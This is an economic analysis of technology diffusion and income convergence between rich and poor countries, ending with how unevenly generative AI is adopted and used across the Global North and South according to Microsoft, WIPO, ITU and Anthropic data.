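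In 2001 Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti made a similar argument about skills. Firms in rich countries do most of the inventing and design technologies for the skilled workers they employ. Less skilled workers get less out of the same technologies, so productivity differs between countries even if all have immediate access to every invention.

The intensity estimates fit Basu and Weil better than Acemoglu and Zilibotti. Tractors and harvesters, which save labour, have some of the lowest relative intensities, as expected if farms in poor countries have plenty of workers and little capital. Relative intensity is about twice as high for personal computers as for cars, even though computers arguably demand more skill. Comin and Mestieri also note that industrial technologies before 1850 favoured unskilled workers, yet incomes diverged then too. A skill mismatch could still help explain divergence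 in the twentieth century, when lags mattered less.

These theories imply that even when a country gets early access to a new technology, someone must still adapt it to local conditions, or the country must acquire the capital and skills it requires. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* similarly argues that countries must adapt imported AI tools to local languages, institutions and data. It also argues that cheap AI tools can give millions of people access to scarce expertise. If so, AI could make up for some of the skills poor countries lack, whereas the technologies in Acemoglu and Zilibotti's model require those skills.

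### Income convergence since the 1990s

The simulation ends in 2000, around the time poor countries began, on average, to grow faster than rich ones. Income per person in the United States was 17 times that in India in 1950 and nearly 30 times by 1990. By 2017 the ratio had fallen to 9, according to Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021) in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*.

Incomes converge when countries that started out poorer grow faster. Three separate datasets show clear convergence only for periods beginning after about 1995, and it was very slow. At the rate estimated for 124 countries between 2000 and 2019, the average developing country would need about 170 years to close half the gap between its income and its long-run level. At the rate of 2 percent a year that economists often quote, it would need 35 years.

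Growth in poor countries improved partly because the share of low-income countries with negative average growth fell from 42 percent in the 1980s to 16 percent in the 2000s and 2010s. Middle-income countries grew fastest, while slow growth in sub-Saharan Africa held back the overall rate of convergence. Even so, Patel and colleagues found no meaningful fall in the spread of incomes between countries. This can happen even if poorer countries grow faster on average, because good and bad luck can continue to widen the income gaps between countries.

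In *Converging to Convergence*, Kremer, Willis and You (2021) also found income convergence since 2000 and attributed it to both faster growth in poor countries and slower growth at the frontier. Patel and colleagues put more weight on growth in poor countries. In *Convergence from Above*, Imam (2026) estimated that about a third of measured income convergence between 1960 and 2019 came from richer countries falling back. He found that countries with incomes above the level predicted by their investment, population trends and human capital later grew more slowly.

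Acemoglu and Molina (2021), in *Comment on "Converging to Convergence"*, dispute that there was any major change. They argue that Kremer and colleagues' results arise from leaving out country fixed effects, which account for lasting, unmeasured differences between countries. But a regression with fixed effects mostly tests whether a country grows faster when its income is low relative to its own average. This is a good way to study what drives growth, but the simpler comparison without fixed effects is more relevant to the gap between rich and poor countries. Their criticism does not change the fact that poor countries grew faster than rich ones on average after 2000.

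In Comin and Mestieri's model, by contrast, non-Western incomes are still growing about half a percentage point a year more slowly than Western ones in 2000, and if lags and intensity stay at their 1983 levels, the non-Western growth rate takes roughly another century to catch up. So either poor countries have begun to use technologies more intensively, or their incomes have grown for other reasons.

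Verma (2024) offers some evidence for other reasons. Outside sub-Saharan Africa, incomes converged between 1980 and 2019 even though total factor productivity, the output that capital and labour do not account for, diverged. The convergence came entirely from physical capital and human capital (skills and education). But this does not rule out a role for technology. National accounts count tractors as capital, so when farmers buy better ones, some of the benefit may appear as capital accumulation. Because of this problem, Comin and Mestieri compare their simulation with growth in income per person instead of total factor productivity.

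More recent data suggest that income convergence has stalled. Paul and Sumner, in an article for the University of Manchester's Global Development Institute, measured inequality between countries with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all incomes are equal and approaches 1 when inequality is extreme. With each country counted equally, the coefficient fell from about 0.60 in 1990 to 0.52 in 2015 and has barely moved since. When countries are weighted by population, the fall is much larger, from 0.68 to 0.44, but without China and India the weighted coefficient rose from about 0.55 in 1990 to over 0.62 in 2024.

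The World Bank (2026) reported in January that about one in four developing economies had lower income per person at the end of 2025 than in 2019, while nearly all advanced economies had higher income per person. In June, its *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) warned that developing economies other than China and India were on course to lose nearly a decade of income convergence. According to Fortune (2026), the same edition found that almost half of developing economies had not narrowed the income gap since 2019.

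Inequality between individuals has kept falling. Brookings estimates in *The present and future of global inequality* that the ratio of spending by the richest tenth of the world's people to spending by the poorest half fell from about 20 in 2020 to 18 in 2025. This is consistent with the World Bank's findings because a measure based on individuals gives far more weight to populous countries and also reflects changes within them.

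The stall does not necessarily mean that the model was right after all. The World Bank attributes the lost ground to shocks since 2019, including an energy crisis, none of which are part of the model. In Paul and Sumner's figures, however, convergence had already stopped by about 2015, so those shocks cannot be the whole explanation.

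## Whether mobile and internet technologies broke the pattern

Incomes in poor countries began to catch up in the 1990s, possibly because people there had started to use new technologies more intensively. Carsten Fink, Maria de las Mercedes Menéndez and Julio Raffo found signs of this shift in a 2026 study for WIPO, in which they applied Comin and Mestieri's method to 31 technologies in 139 countries. Most of the technologies came from the CHAT dataset, and they added electric cars, solar power, wind power and three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G).

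Among technologies invented before 1990, intensity of use in developing economies relative to rich ones fell by 0.29 percent with each later year of invention. Among those invented since, it rose by 1.22 percent with each later year. If AI follows the newer trend, poor countries may end up using it about as intensively as rich ones. But the type of data changes at the same point as the trend. The data count users or machines for computers and phones, and people within reach of a signal for the newer networks, so the reversal may partly reflect the change in what is measured.

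### Shorter lags

The average adoption lag in the WIPO study is 41 years, close to earlier estimates. Average lags for individual technologies range from 117 years for cotton spindles to 2 years for 4G. For each year later that a technology was invented, its lag was 1.22 percent shorter in developing economies and 0.68 percent shorter in advanced ones. But some recent technologies still had long lags, averaging 37 years for electric cars and 56 for solar power.

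These contrasts depend partly on the choice of starting date. WIPO dates the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype and solar power from a cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, but it dates 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009. 4G also upgraded a service that already had operators and customers. Its two-year lag is therefore more like the time a new AI model takes to reach a country than the time electricity took.

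In the study, lags for technologies invented after 1990 shortened by 7.0 percent per year of invention in advanced economies and by only 5.4 percent in developing ones. Taken literally, this means rich countries have begun to pull ahead again in how early they get new technologies. But the advanced-economy figure comes from 12 estimates, and its standard error is more than twice the difference between the two rates, so the difference could easily be due to chance. WIPO itself advises caution.

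The method is also too coarse for lags this short. WIPO keeps estimates that date a technology's arrival up to ten years before its invention. That margin matters little for steamships, but it is five times the average lag for 4G. A tenth of the 4G estimates date its arrival at least a year before its launch.

### Coverage and use

The apparent reversal in intensity is abrupt. The line WIPO fitted to older technologies implies that developing economies would use a technology invented in 1990 at about 32 percent of the advanced-economy level, while its line for newer technologies implies about 103 percent for one invented in 1991. Relative use is unlikely to have tripled between one year's inventions and the next.

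The only technologies in the study from after 1990 are 2G, 3G and 4G. For each, the data count the people who live within reach of the network, whether or not they own a phone. The table compares these networks with some of the older technologies.

| Technology | Year of invention | What the data count | Average lag (years) | Average intensity (advanced economies = 100) | Estimates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
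| Electricity | 1882 | Electricity produced | 49 | 46 | 73 of 118 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | Users | 14 | 43 | 71 of 73 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | Computers | 14 | 50 | 63 of 64 |
| Wind power | 1978 | Electricity produced | 23 | 99 | 32 of 53 |
| Internet | 1983 | Users | 6 | 44 | 43 of 45 |
| 2G | 1991 | People within reach | 8 | 110 | 23 of 110 |
| 3G | 2001 | People within reach | 7 | 98 | 43 of 87 |
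| 4G | 2009 | People within reach | 2 | 135 | 32 of 54 |

The most informative comparison is between mobile phones and 2G, one of the networks that phones run on. Developing economies score 43 for mobile phones, measured by people who have one, and 110 for 2G, measured by people who have a signal. A score above 100 does not mean that a larger share of people there have a signal, because the method also adjusts for income and date of arrival.

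Coverage cannot exceed 100 percent of the population, so coverage rates in rich and poor countries tend to converge. Suppose a network reaches 95 percent of people in a rich country and 50 percent in a poor one. The rich country can add only five percentage points, so the gap must close if the poor country keeps building. A single mast also covers everyone around it, including people who will never use it. The number of calls and the amount of data people use have no fixed maximum, so rich countries can keep increasing both.

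The scores for the three networks do not form a clear trend either. They fall from 110 to 98 and then rise to 135, and the rise of 1.22 percent a year is the slope of a line fitted to those three scores. When WIPO fitted all 31 technologies together, the rise after 1990 was only 0.45 percent a year. That version forces the trends for older and newer technologies to start from the same level in 1820, so its result mostly reflects how high the three networks score rather than improvement between generations.

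Only 98 of the 251 country-technology estimates for 2G, 3G and 4G (39 percent) passed WIPO's quality test, compared with 177 of 182 for mobile phones, personal computers and the internet. The ceiling on coverage probably explains part of this. The diffusion equation assumes that use eventually grows along a steady trend, but according to WIPO's chapter, coverage by all three networks has largely levelled off. The 2G series starts in 2000, nine years after the network's launch in Finland, so it misses most of the early growth that shows when a technology arrived. The advanced-economy benchmark for the three networks together comes from only 15 estimates.

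The table also understates every gap somewhat, because its averages for developing economies include advanced economies. WIPO reports that developing economies use the average technology at 53 percent of the advanced-economy level, but 347 of the 1,275 estimates behind that number are for advanced economies, which average 100 by construction. Without them, the figure would be about 43 percent. The averages for individual technologies have the same problem, so developing economies' true scores for computers and the internet must be lower than 50 and 44.

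Wind power is better evidence that the pattern can break, because its data measure the electricity turbines produced. Developing economies score 99, practically level with advanced ones. However, the data cover only 53 countries, with usable estimates for 32, and exclude countries without wind farms. Wind power also needs only a few buyers, such as utilities, while computers and AI need millions of people and firms to change how they work.

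The low score for mobile phones might be out of date. The CHAT data end in 2003, when mobile phones were still new in much of Africa and Asia, whereas the coverage data continue to 2023. If use caught up with coverage in those twenty years, the network scores would be a fair guide after all. We can check this with recent figures on internet use.

### People who have a signal but stay offline

*The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (GSMA, 2025), a report by the trade association of mobile network operators, divides people who do not use mobile internet into a "coverage gap" of those who live beyond the reach of mobile broadband and a "usage gap" of those who live within reach but are not online. In the latest count (GSMA, 2026), 4.8 billion people use mobile internet on their own device, and 3.1 billion are in the usage gap. Only about a tenth of the people who do not use mobile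 internet are in the coverage gap.

The gap between coverage and use is larger in Africa. Mobile broadband covers 92 percent of the population, and 28 percent use it, according to GSMA's *Africa's Digital Progress Accelerates* (2026). Worldwide, the figures a year earlier were 96 and 58 percent (GSMA, 2025). Africa therefore almost matches the world average in coverage but has about half the average rate of use. Even 4G, the network with the highest score in the WIPO study, covered 83 percent of Africans in 2025 (Baburajan, *GSMA Digital Africa Index 2026*, 2026).

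Use has not kept up with coverage over time either. Between 2015 and 2024, the share of Africans without a signal fell from 41 to 9 percent, while the usage gap grew by nearly 20 percentage points, as TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* reports from GSMA data. These figures imply that coverage rose by 32 points and use by little more than 12, so a study based on coverage would have greatly overstated the growth in use.

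Most people in the usage gap don't own a phone that can go online. An entry-level one costs the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44 percent of their average monthly income, and 76 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. GSMA calls the price of handsets the biggest barrier to getting online, followed by a lack of digital skills. GSMA represents mobile operators, so it has some interest in blaming handset prices instead of data prices. Data is also expensive in the least developed countries, where the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1 percent of average income, about five times the global figure (ITU, 2026).

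Phones are getting more expensive, partly because of AI. Data centres use the same kinds of memory chips as phones, and GSMA reports that memory prices more than tripled between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Analysts forecast the largest annual fall in smartphone shipments on record, mainly because sales of phones costing less than $100 have collapsed. The number of people who started using mobile internet had already fallen from 190 million in 2024 to 160 million in 2025.

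ITU defines internet use more broadly than GSMA, counting anyone who goes online in any way, including on a shared device. By that measure, 93 percent of people in high-income countries and 32 percent in low-income countries use the internet in 2026, although 97 percent of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network. The low-income figure was 23 percent in ITU's previous edition. Some of the increase may come from better data, since ITU revises its estimates every year.

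### How much data people use

Internet users in low-income countries also use less data. According to ITU, the average mobile broadband subscription carries 20 gigabytes a month in high-income countries and 3.4 in low-income countries, a ratio of about six. The ratio was about eight in ITU's *Growth in Internet traffic remains strong* (2024) and *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025), so the gap per subscription may be narrowing.

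People in high-income countries are also almost three times as likely to be online as people in low-income countries. If subscriptions per person differ by the same factor, mobile data use per person is roughly 17 times as high.

In 2025, fixed connections such as home fibre carried almost five times as much data as mobile networks did. ITU's *5G subscriptions already represent more than one-third of all mobile broadband subscriptions* (2025) reports 39 fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people in high-income countries and 0.6 in low-income countries. Each fixed subscription in a high-income country also carries about twice as much data as one in a low-income country, so high-income countries use more than 100 times as much fixed-line data per person.

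The World Bank found that the overall gap in data use was still widening in 2023, when median traffic in high-income countries rose from 1,200 to 1,400 gigabytes per person. Between 2023 and 2024, internet speeds rose by half in high-income and upper-middle-income countries and stagnated in poorer ones.

People in some lower-income countries use mobile data intensively. In 2025 the average active smartphone in India, Nepal and Bhutan used 37 gigabytes a month, compared with 25 in Western Europe and North America, according to the equipment maker Ericsson's *Mobile traffic growth outlook*. These figures overstate South Asia's relative internet use, because they exclude people without smartphones and because Europeans and Americans do much of their browsing over home Wi-Fi. Still, they suggest that low income does not by itself keep people from using a technology heavily once they have a device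 and an affordable connection.

Data volume is also an imperfect guide to AI use. Text takes far less data than films, so someone with a small data plan can exchange many messages with a chatbot. But the figures do show that phone and internet use did not catch up with coverage after 2003, at least in the poorest countries.

### What leapfrogging achieved

WIPO calls its mobile network scores compelling evidence of leapfrogging, or skipping an older technology for its successor. Leapfrogging did happen with the telephone. ITU estimates that 57 percent of people aged ten and over in low-income countries now own a mobile phone. Most of them never had a landline. In high-income countries more than 95 percent own a mobile phone, but this gap is far smaller than it ever was for landlines.

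But by skipping landlines, low-income countries also missed the wires that later carried home and office broadband. In those countries a fixed broadband subscription, where available, costs more than a quarter of the average income, according to ITU's *Affordability of ICT services* (2025). Most people go online only by phone, which is enough for messages and payments but awkward for writing software or keeping a company's accounts.

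Each new generation of mobile network can also reopen the gap. 5G, which is not among WIPO's 31 technologies, reaches 86 percent of people in high-income countries and 4 percent in low-income countries. Coverage of 2G, 3G and 4G evened out once rich countries had little left to cover, but by then operators in those countries had moved on to a newer generation.

### Which precedent fits AI

WIPO has no estimates for generative AI but is cautiously optimistic about its spread. It argues mainly that generative AI, like 3G and 4G, relies on digital infrastructure that already exists, so its use may converge in the same way. Many AI tools are free or cheap because their developers compete for early users, and several middle-income countries, including India and Brazil, already use AI more than their incomes would predict. WIPO also suggests that language models could speed up the spread of other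 technologies by making technical knowledge easier to find and adapt.

WIPO cautions that the recent narrowing may simply reflect the nature of the newest technologies, which are cheaper and easier to adapt and scale up, and that the list of technologies is not exhaustive. The three economists note that intensity and incomes began to converge at about the same time but do not claim that one caused the other. They expect poor internet access, a shortage of skills and data centres, and AI's weaker performance in languages other than English to limit its use in low-income countries.

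Existing infrastructure helps explain why AI can arrive quickly, but it is a weaker basis for forecasting use, because a chatbot needs a device and a working internet connection, not just a signal. Only about a third of people in low-income countries use the internet. Even if all of them used AI, the share of AI users would be about a third of what it could be in high-income countries. Other people could benefit only indirectly, for example through a nurse or farm adviser who uses AI on their behalf.

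AI use also has no natural limit. One person may ask a chatbot a question a week while a company keeps hundreds of AI agents working all day, and both count as users. Access to AI, which could soon be nearly universal among people who are online, therefore resembles network coverage, but computers and the internet are the better precedent for how intensively people will use AI.

On that precedent, developing economies would use AI somewhat less than half as intensively as advanced economies, about the same ratio as for electricity. That is far below the parity that the network scores suggest, but well above the 24 to 28 percent that WIPO's estimates imply for cars and telephones. The gap could be smaller for AI than it was for computers because people can start using AI on a phone they already own. It could also be larger, since a personal computer is a single purchase, while heavy users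 of AI have to keep paying for it.

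## How far AI use has spread across countries

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, more than 70 percent of visits came from the United States. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu and Wang, 2025), a World Bank study of website traffic, found that the US share fell to about 25 percent within a month. That is still a large share for a country with about 4 percent of the world's people. But the telephone typically took decades to reach a country and the internet took years, while most of ChatGPT's traffic came from outside the United States within weeks. The World Bank later estimated that about half a billion people in 209 countries were using generative AI.

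Like WIPO, Liu and Wang found that several middle-income countries use generative AI more than their incomes predict. In Jordan, for example, 27.0 percent of working-age people used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3 percent in the United States, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). Japan, which is far richer than Jordan, ranked only 48th in AI use in early 2026.

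But these are exceptions. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Microsoft's method, reports a rank correlation of 0.83 between a country's income per person and its share of AI users. AI arrived almost everywhere at once, but people in rich countries are much more likely to use it.

### Microsoft's estimates

Microsoft publishes the most regular international figures on AI use. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product at least once during a given period. It reports averages for the Global North (rich industrialised countries such as the United States, Japan and South Korea) and the Global South (most of Africa and Latin America, and much of Asia).

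The figures for early 2026 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft released its latest estimates, for the second quarter, in September, and the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported them.

| Period | Global North (%) | Global South (%) | World (%) | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio of North to South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 15.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 |
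| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 16.3 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 17.8 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 18.8 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The world averages imply that about four-fifths of working-age people live in the Global South. Roughly two-thirds of AI users therefore live there, even though people in the South are less likely to use AI than people in the North.

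Whether AI adoption in the North and South is diverging depends on how growth is measured. Microsoft wrote in its first-quarter report that adoption was growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South. That is true in percentage points, since the North gained 2.8 and the South 1.3. Relative to where each group started, users per head grew by 11 percent in the North and 9 percent in the South. In the second quarter, the South grew slightly faster on this relative measure, by 5.2 percent against 4.7 percent.

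Use also varies widely among the countries within these averages. In the first quarter of 2026 the United Arab Emirates led with 70.1 percent, followed by Singapore with 63.4 percent. The United States came 21st, with 31.3 percent. Use in South Korea rose from 25.9 to 37.1 percent in less than a year. Over the same period, the share of users grew by at least 25 percent in several poorer Asian countries, including Laos, Cambodia and Kyrgyzstan, compared with 18 percent in the South as a whole.

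### From Windows logs to national estimates

Microsoft cannot observe everyone who uses AI, so it starts from Windows computers and scales up:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer or tablet × mobile scaling factor

The raw data are records of visits to AI sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot by people who let Windows send diagnostic data. Misra and colleagues exclude anyone active for less than 90 minutes in a month, because including people who rarely use their computers would make AI use look less common than it is.

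In some countries, particularly in parts of Europe, most users refuse to share data. For these countries, Misra and colleagues blend the country's own figure with the world average. If people in a country are half as likely to share data as the average user worldwide, the two figures get equal weight. This makes the estimates less noisy, but it also pulls those for countries with heavy AI use down towards the world average.

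For the second term in the formula, Misra and colleagues estimate the number of computers and tablets per working-age person, then rescale it so that the country with the fewest devices gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. The rescaled figure shows where a country stands relative to others, not how many of its people have a computer. The researchers set the minimum at 0.1 to raise the estimates for the poorest countries, which would otherwise look implausibly low.

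Misra and colleagues make their boldest assumption about phones, which is that AI use divides between phones and computers in the same proportion as web traffic. They multiply the share of people who use AI on a computer by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, which they take from the analytics company StatCounter. If 5 percent of people in a country use AI on a computer and phones carry three times as much web traffic as computers, they infer that 15 percent use AI on a phone. They then add the two shares and subtract 0.75 percentage points for people who do both, treating the two habits as unrelated, which gives a total of 19.25 percent.

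If phone traffic in that country were only half as likely to involve AI, the correct total would be about 12 percent. This could easily happen where few people have computers, because those who do are disproportionately students and office workers. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions about phones are hard to validate. They also note that people who use AI on a computer are probably more likely to use it on a phone, so the method subtracts too little for overlap.

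Most of these choices make the gap between North and South look smaller than it is, but Microsoft's figures may exaggerate how much it has widened. The adjustment for phones raises the estimates but doesn't change their trend, which is based on computer use. If people in the South are taking up AI mainly on phones, the figures miss some of that growth.

Misra and colleagues also warn that data are limited for Russia, Iran and parts of China. They combine eight East African countries, including Ethiopia, Tanzania and Uganda, into a single estimate because each has too little traffic or falls short on other criteria. China's figure affects the averages most. If Microsoft counts China in the South, the country has nearly a quarter of the South's working-age people, so an error of ten percentage points in its figure would move the southern average by more than two points.

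### Checks against surveys and web traffic

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports on nationally representative surveys, found that 60.8 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2026, nearly twice Microsoft's first-quarter estimate of 31.3 percent. A few months of growth cannot explain the difference, because Microsoft's estimate had risen by only three points since the second half of 2025. Survey respondents can report using AI on any device and in any app, whereas Microsoft infers most of this use from visits to websites on computers.

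It is unclear whether Microsoft undercounts users in other countries by as much. If it misses half of them everywhere, the ratio of 1.8 between North and South is right, but the true gap is about 25 percentage points. If it misses half of them only in the North, the true ratio is about 3.6. Misra and colleagues found few comparable surveys outside the United States, so both possibilities are hard to rule out.

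Web traffic data provide a check across many more countries. Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, an update of the original World Bank study, found that income per person strongly predicted how fast adoption grew, and concluded that global inequality in AI use was deepening. This supports Microsoft's finding that use has risen by more percentage points in rich countries, but traffic data count visits rather than people, so one very active user can count as much as dozens of occasional ones. Misra and colleagues add that estimates of use among internet users leave out the roughly one-third of the world's population without reliable internet access.

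Measuring only ChatGPT traffic would also be misleading. ChatGPT attracted over 80 percent of visits to the 40 most popular generative AI tools in March 2024, but other tools are concentrated in particular markets. Several Chinese tools get more than 90 percent of their traffic from China. According to Microsoft, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek has 89 percent of the market in China, 56 percent in Belarus and 43 percent in Russia. It is also two to four times as popular in Africa as in other regions. A study that left out DeepSeek would underestimate AI use in countries where American services are restricted or expensive.

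### How identical curves produce a widening gap

The gap between North and South grew from 10.6 to 12.6 percentage points between the second half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. This increase does not by itself show divergence, because the gap would have grown somewhat even if the South were following exactly the same path as the North a few years later. Growth on an S-shaped curve speeds up until the halfway point, so the group that is further along gains more points each year until it nears its ceiling and the other group catches up.

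To remove this effect, we can compare log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of users to non-users. If use follows the logistic curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn, with a ceiling of 100 percent, log-odds rise by the same amount every year. When one group follows the same curve a fixed number of years behind another, the gap between their log-odds stays constant.

In the second half of 2025, the log-odds of AI use were −1.115 in the North and −1.807 in the South, a gap of 0.69. By the second quarter of 2026 they were −0.905 and −1.643, a gap of 0.74, so the South fell slightly further behind. If the log-odds gap had stayed at 0.69, the South would have reached 16.8 percent instead of 16.2, and the gap in percentage points would still have widened, from 10.6 to 12.0. About 1.4 of the 2 points of widening therefore reflect the shape of the logistic curve.

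If the log-odds gap stayed at 0.74, the gap in percentage points would keep growing until it peaked at 18 points, when about 59 percent of people in the North and 41 percent in the South used AI. It would then shrink to zero. The gap could therefore widen in the next few reports even if the South later caught up completely.

### Estimating the usage lag

The usage lag, calculated the same way, is here the number of years since the North used AI as much as the South does now. It equals the gap in log-odds divided by the yearly rise in log-odds.

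The South was using AI in mid-2026 about as much as the North had in mid-2024, a lag of 2.0 years. This lag is the gap between them in log-odds, 0.738, divided by the average yearly rise, 0.373. Between the last two periods, log-odds rose by 0.210 in the North and 0.164 in the South, an average of 0.187. The yearly figure assumes that these periods' estimates describe the end of December 2025 and the end of June 2026, half a year apart.

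This calculation assumes that both groups follow the same curve, that the curve is logistic with a ceiling of 100 percent, and that Microsoft's figures are right. The table shows how changing one of these assumptions, or the way of measuring speed, affects the result.

| Change to the calculation | Usage lag (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| Only the North's speed | 1.8 |
| Only the South's speed | 2.3 |
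| Average speed since the first half of 2025 | 2.6 |
| Estimates dated to the middle of each period | 2.5 |
| Both groups level off at 60 percent | 2.0 |
| Twice as many users in both groups | 2.0 |
| Twice as many users in the North only | 3.9 |
| North levels off at 90 percent, South at 66 percent | 0.9 |

The estimated lag changes little with the curve's ceiling if both groups have the same one, but it changes much more if the groups differ. If Microsoft undercounts users only in the North, the estimated lag is longer than ChatGPT had existed, so the two groups could not be on the same curve. The last row sets each group's ceiling at Microsoft's figure for the share of its people who use the internet, which cuts the lag by more than half.

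Another reason for caution is that a simple logistic curve cannot describe the whole period since ChatGPT's release. If the log-odds of use in the North had risen at 0.373 a year throughout, nearly 10 percent of people there would have been using generative AI on the day ChatGPT came out. Use must have grown faster than that at first.

A rough check on the lag does not depend on the curve. Microsoft reports that the number of AI users grew by 35 percent worldwide and 25 percent in the United States from October 2024 to late 2025. If use in the North had been as low as 16.2 percent in October 2024, it would have had to grow by more than half over the same period. The North therefore probably passed that level before October 2024, which puts the lag at 20 months or more.

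ChatGPT was about three and a half years old in mid-2026, so a two-year lag is 56 percent of its age, close to the shares that Comin and colleagues found for electricity and personal computers. The match is only approximate, because their figures compare individual countries with the United States, while the two-year lag is between two large groups. Still, it gives little reason to think that AI use is spreading unusually evenly for a technology of its age.

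A single lag also doesn't describe the Global South well, because its countries are adopting AI at different speeds. Some could close a two-year lag while others fall further behind. A country's path can also change quickly. South Korea trailed the United States slightly in the first half of 2025 and was almost six points ahead by early 2026.

### A later South or a lower ceiling

Suppose the South started adopting AI at the same time as the North and is moving through its adoption curve at the same speed, but will level off at 56 percent of the North's eventual share. The North's share would then stay about 1.78 times the South's. If the South is merely late, that ratio should fall towards 1.

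The ratio has barely moved so far, which slightly favours a lower ceiling, but the two explanations lead to almost the same prediction over such a short period. Based on the figures for the second half of 2025, AI use in the South should have reached 16.8 percent by the second quarter of 2026 if the South was merely late, and 16.4 percent if it had a lower ceiling. Microsoft's estimate was 16.2 percent. An error of two percentage points in the estimate for China would be enough to produce a difference as large as the 0.4 points between the predictions.

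The next table projects both explanations from the latest figures, assuming that everyone in the North eventually uses AI.

| Share using AI in the North (%) | South, if merely late (%) | South, if its ceiling is lower (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 28.8 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 40 | 24.2 | 22.5 |
| 60 | 41.8 | 33.8 |
| 80 | 65.7 | 45.0 |

AI use in the North rose 5.9 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. At about six points a year, it would reach 40 percent around the middle of 2028, when the two paths for the South would still be less than two points apart. Those paths would separate clearly only in the early 2030s, unless adoption speeds up.

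The ceiling on AI use in the North is also unknown. Misra and colleagues observed in 2025 that use seemed to level off at 25 to 40 percent in richer countries, and suggested that this might be a ceiling under current conditions. Five economies were already above 40 percent in the first half of 2025, and ten were by early 2026. Use in the United Arab Emirates, the leading country, still rose 6.1 points between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Comparing countries at a single point in time can suggest a plateau even when use is still rising in all of them.

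The South's ceiling also depends on how many people are online. About 66 percent of people there use the internet, compared with 90 percent in the North. Dividing the share of people who use AI by the share who are online gives about 23 percent in the South and 31 percent in the North for the first quarter of 2026. This reduces the ratio between North and South from 1.8 to 1.3. The comparison is rough because the internet figures cover people of all ages, but it suggests that lower internet use accounts for around half of the relative gap. If people who are now offline come online and take up AI as others have, the South's ceiling will rise, and its lower ceiling today will look in hindsight like a delay.

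## How intensively AI is used where it has arrived

In mid-2026 the share of people who used AI was about 1.8 times as high in the Global North as in the Global South. Someone who asks a free chatbot one question a month counts the same in that figure as someone who pays for several agents and keeps them working all day. If the average user in the North also does more with AI, use per person is more than 1.8 times as high there, just as the gap in mobile data use is larger than the gap in internet users.

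### Ways of measuring use

Developers and researchers have several possible measures of how much people use AI. Many of them use tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per user | How often people turn to a chatbot | How much work each message sets off |
| Tokens per user | How much text the model processes | Whether the result was worth anything |
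| Paid subscriptions | Willingness to pay for better models | Free use, and how much subscribers use their plans |
| Use through programming interfaces (APIs) | AI inside other software and company systems | Where the people who benefit live |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | How far AI has entered people's jobs | How often they do each task, and how well |
| Compute consumed per person | All use, including agents | Efficiency gains that let a model do the same work with fewer chips |

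Message counts are becoming a worse measure of how intensively people use AI as agents spread. In June Anthropic (2026), which develops Claude, compared sessions that produced a blog post or article. The median conversation in its chat and office products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, its agent for programmers, contained one human prompt. Counting messages would therefore make people who delegate the whole job look like lighter users.

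How fast use seems to grow also depends on the measure. OpenAI (2025) reported that its business customers sent eight times as many ChatGPT messages as a year earlier, while the average organisation's use of reasoning tokens through the API rose 320-fold. Reasoning tokens are the text a model generates while working out an answer.

Tokens are only a rough guide to value. Anthropic found that conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations tend to use more tokens. For example, conversations about marketing managers' tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens as those about editors' tasks, and marketing managers earn about twice as much. But conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, even though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much.

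Other measures leave out some categories of use. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* relies on counts of unique visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so it excludes AI that companies build into their own software. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) introduces data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. These data show which activities people use ChatGPT for, but not what share of the work in those countries they do with it.

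### Claude use and national income

Anthropic publishes the most detailed comparison between countries. Its AI Usage Index is a ratio:

index = country's share of Claude.ai use / country's share of the world's working-age population

On Anthropic's index of Claude use, a country scores 1 if its share of use equals its share of the working-age population. The first country scores, from September 2025, were 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Use per working-age person was thus 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. Like most country-level data, the index does not separate the number of users from use per user.

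Income predicts the scores well. Anthropic found that countries with 1 percent higher income per person had scores 0.7 percent higher on average. At that rate, people in a country with ten times the income per person of another would use Claude about five times as much, but the poorer country would use about twice as much Claude per dollar of output.

Relative to output alone, then, poor countries don't use Claude less intensively. Comin and Mestieri's measure of intensity also adjusts for wages, so a low-wage country must use more of a technology than its output suggests to count as equally intensive. With the average response to costs that they found for older technologies, this adjustment would turn the poorer country's advantage into a large shortfall. The same adjustment probably doesn't suit AI, because firms have less reason to pay for software that does a worker's job where wages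 are low.

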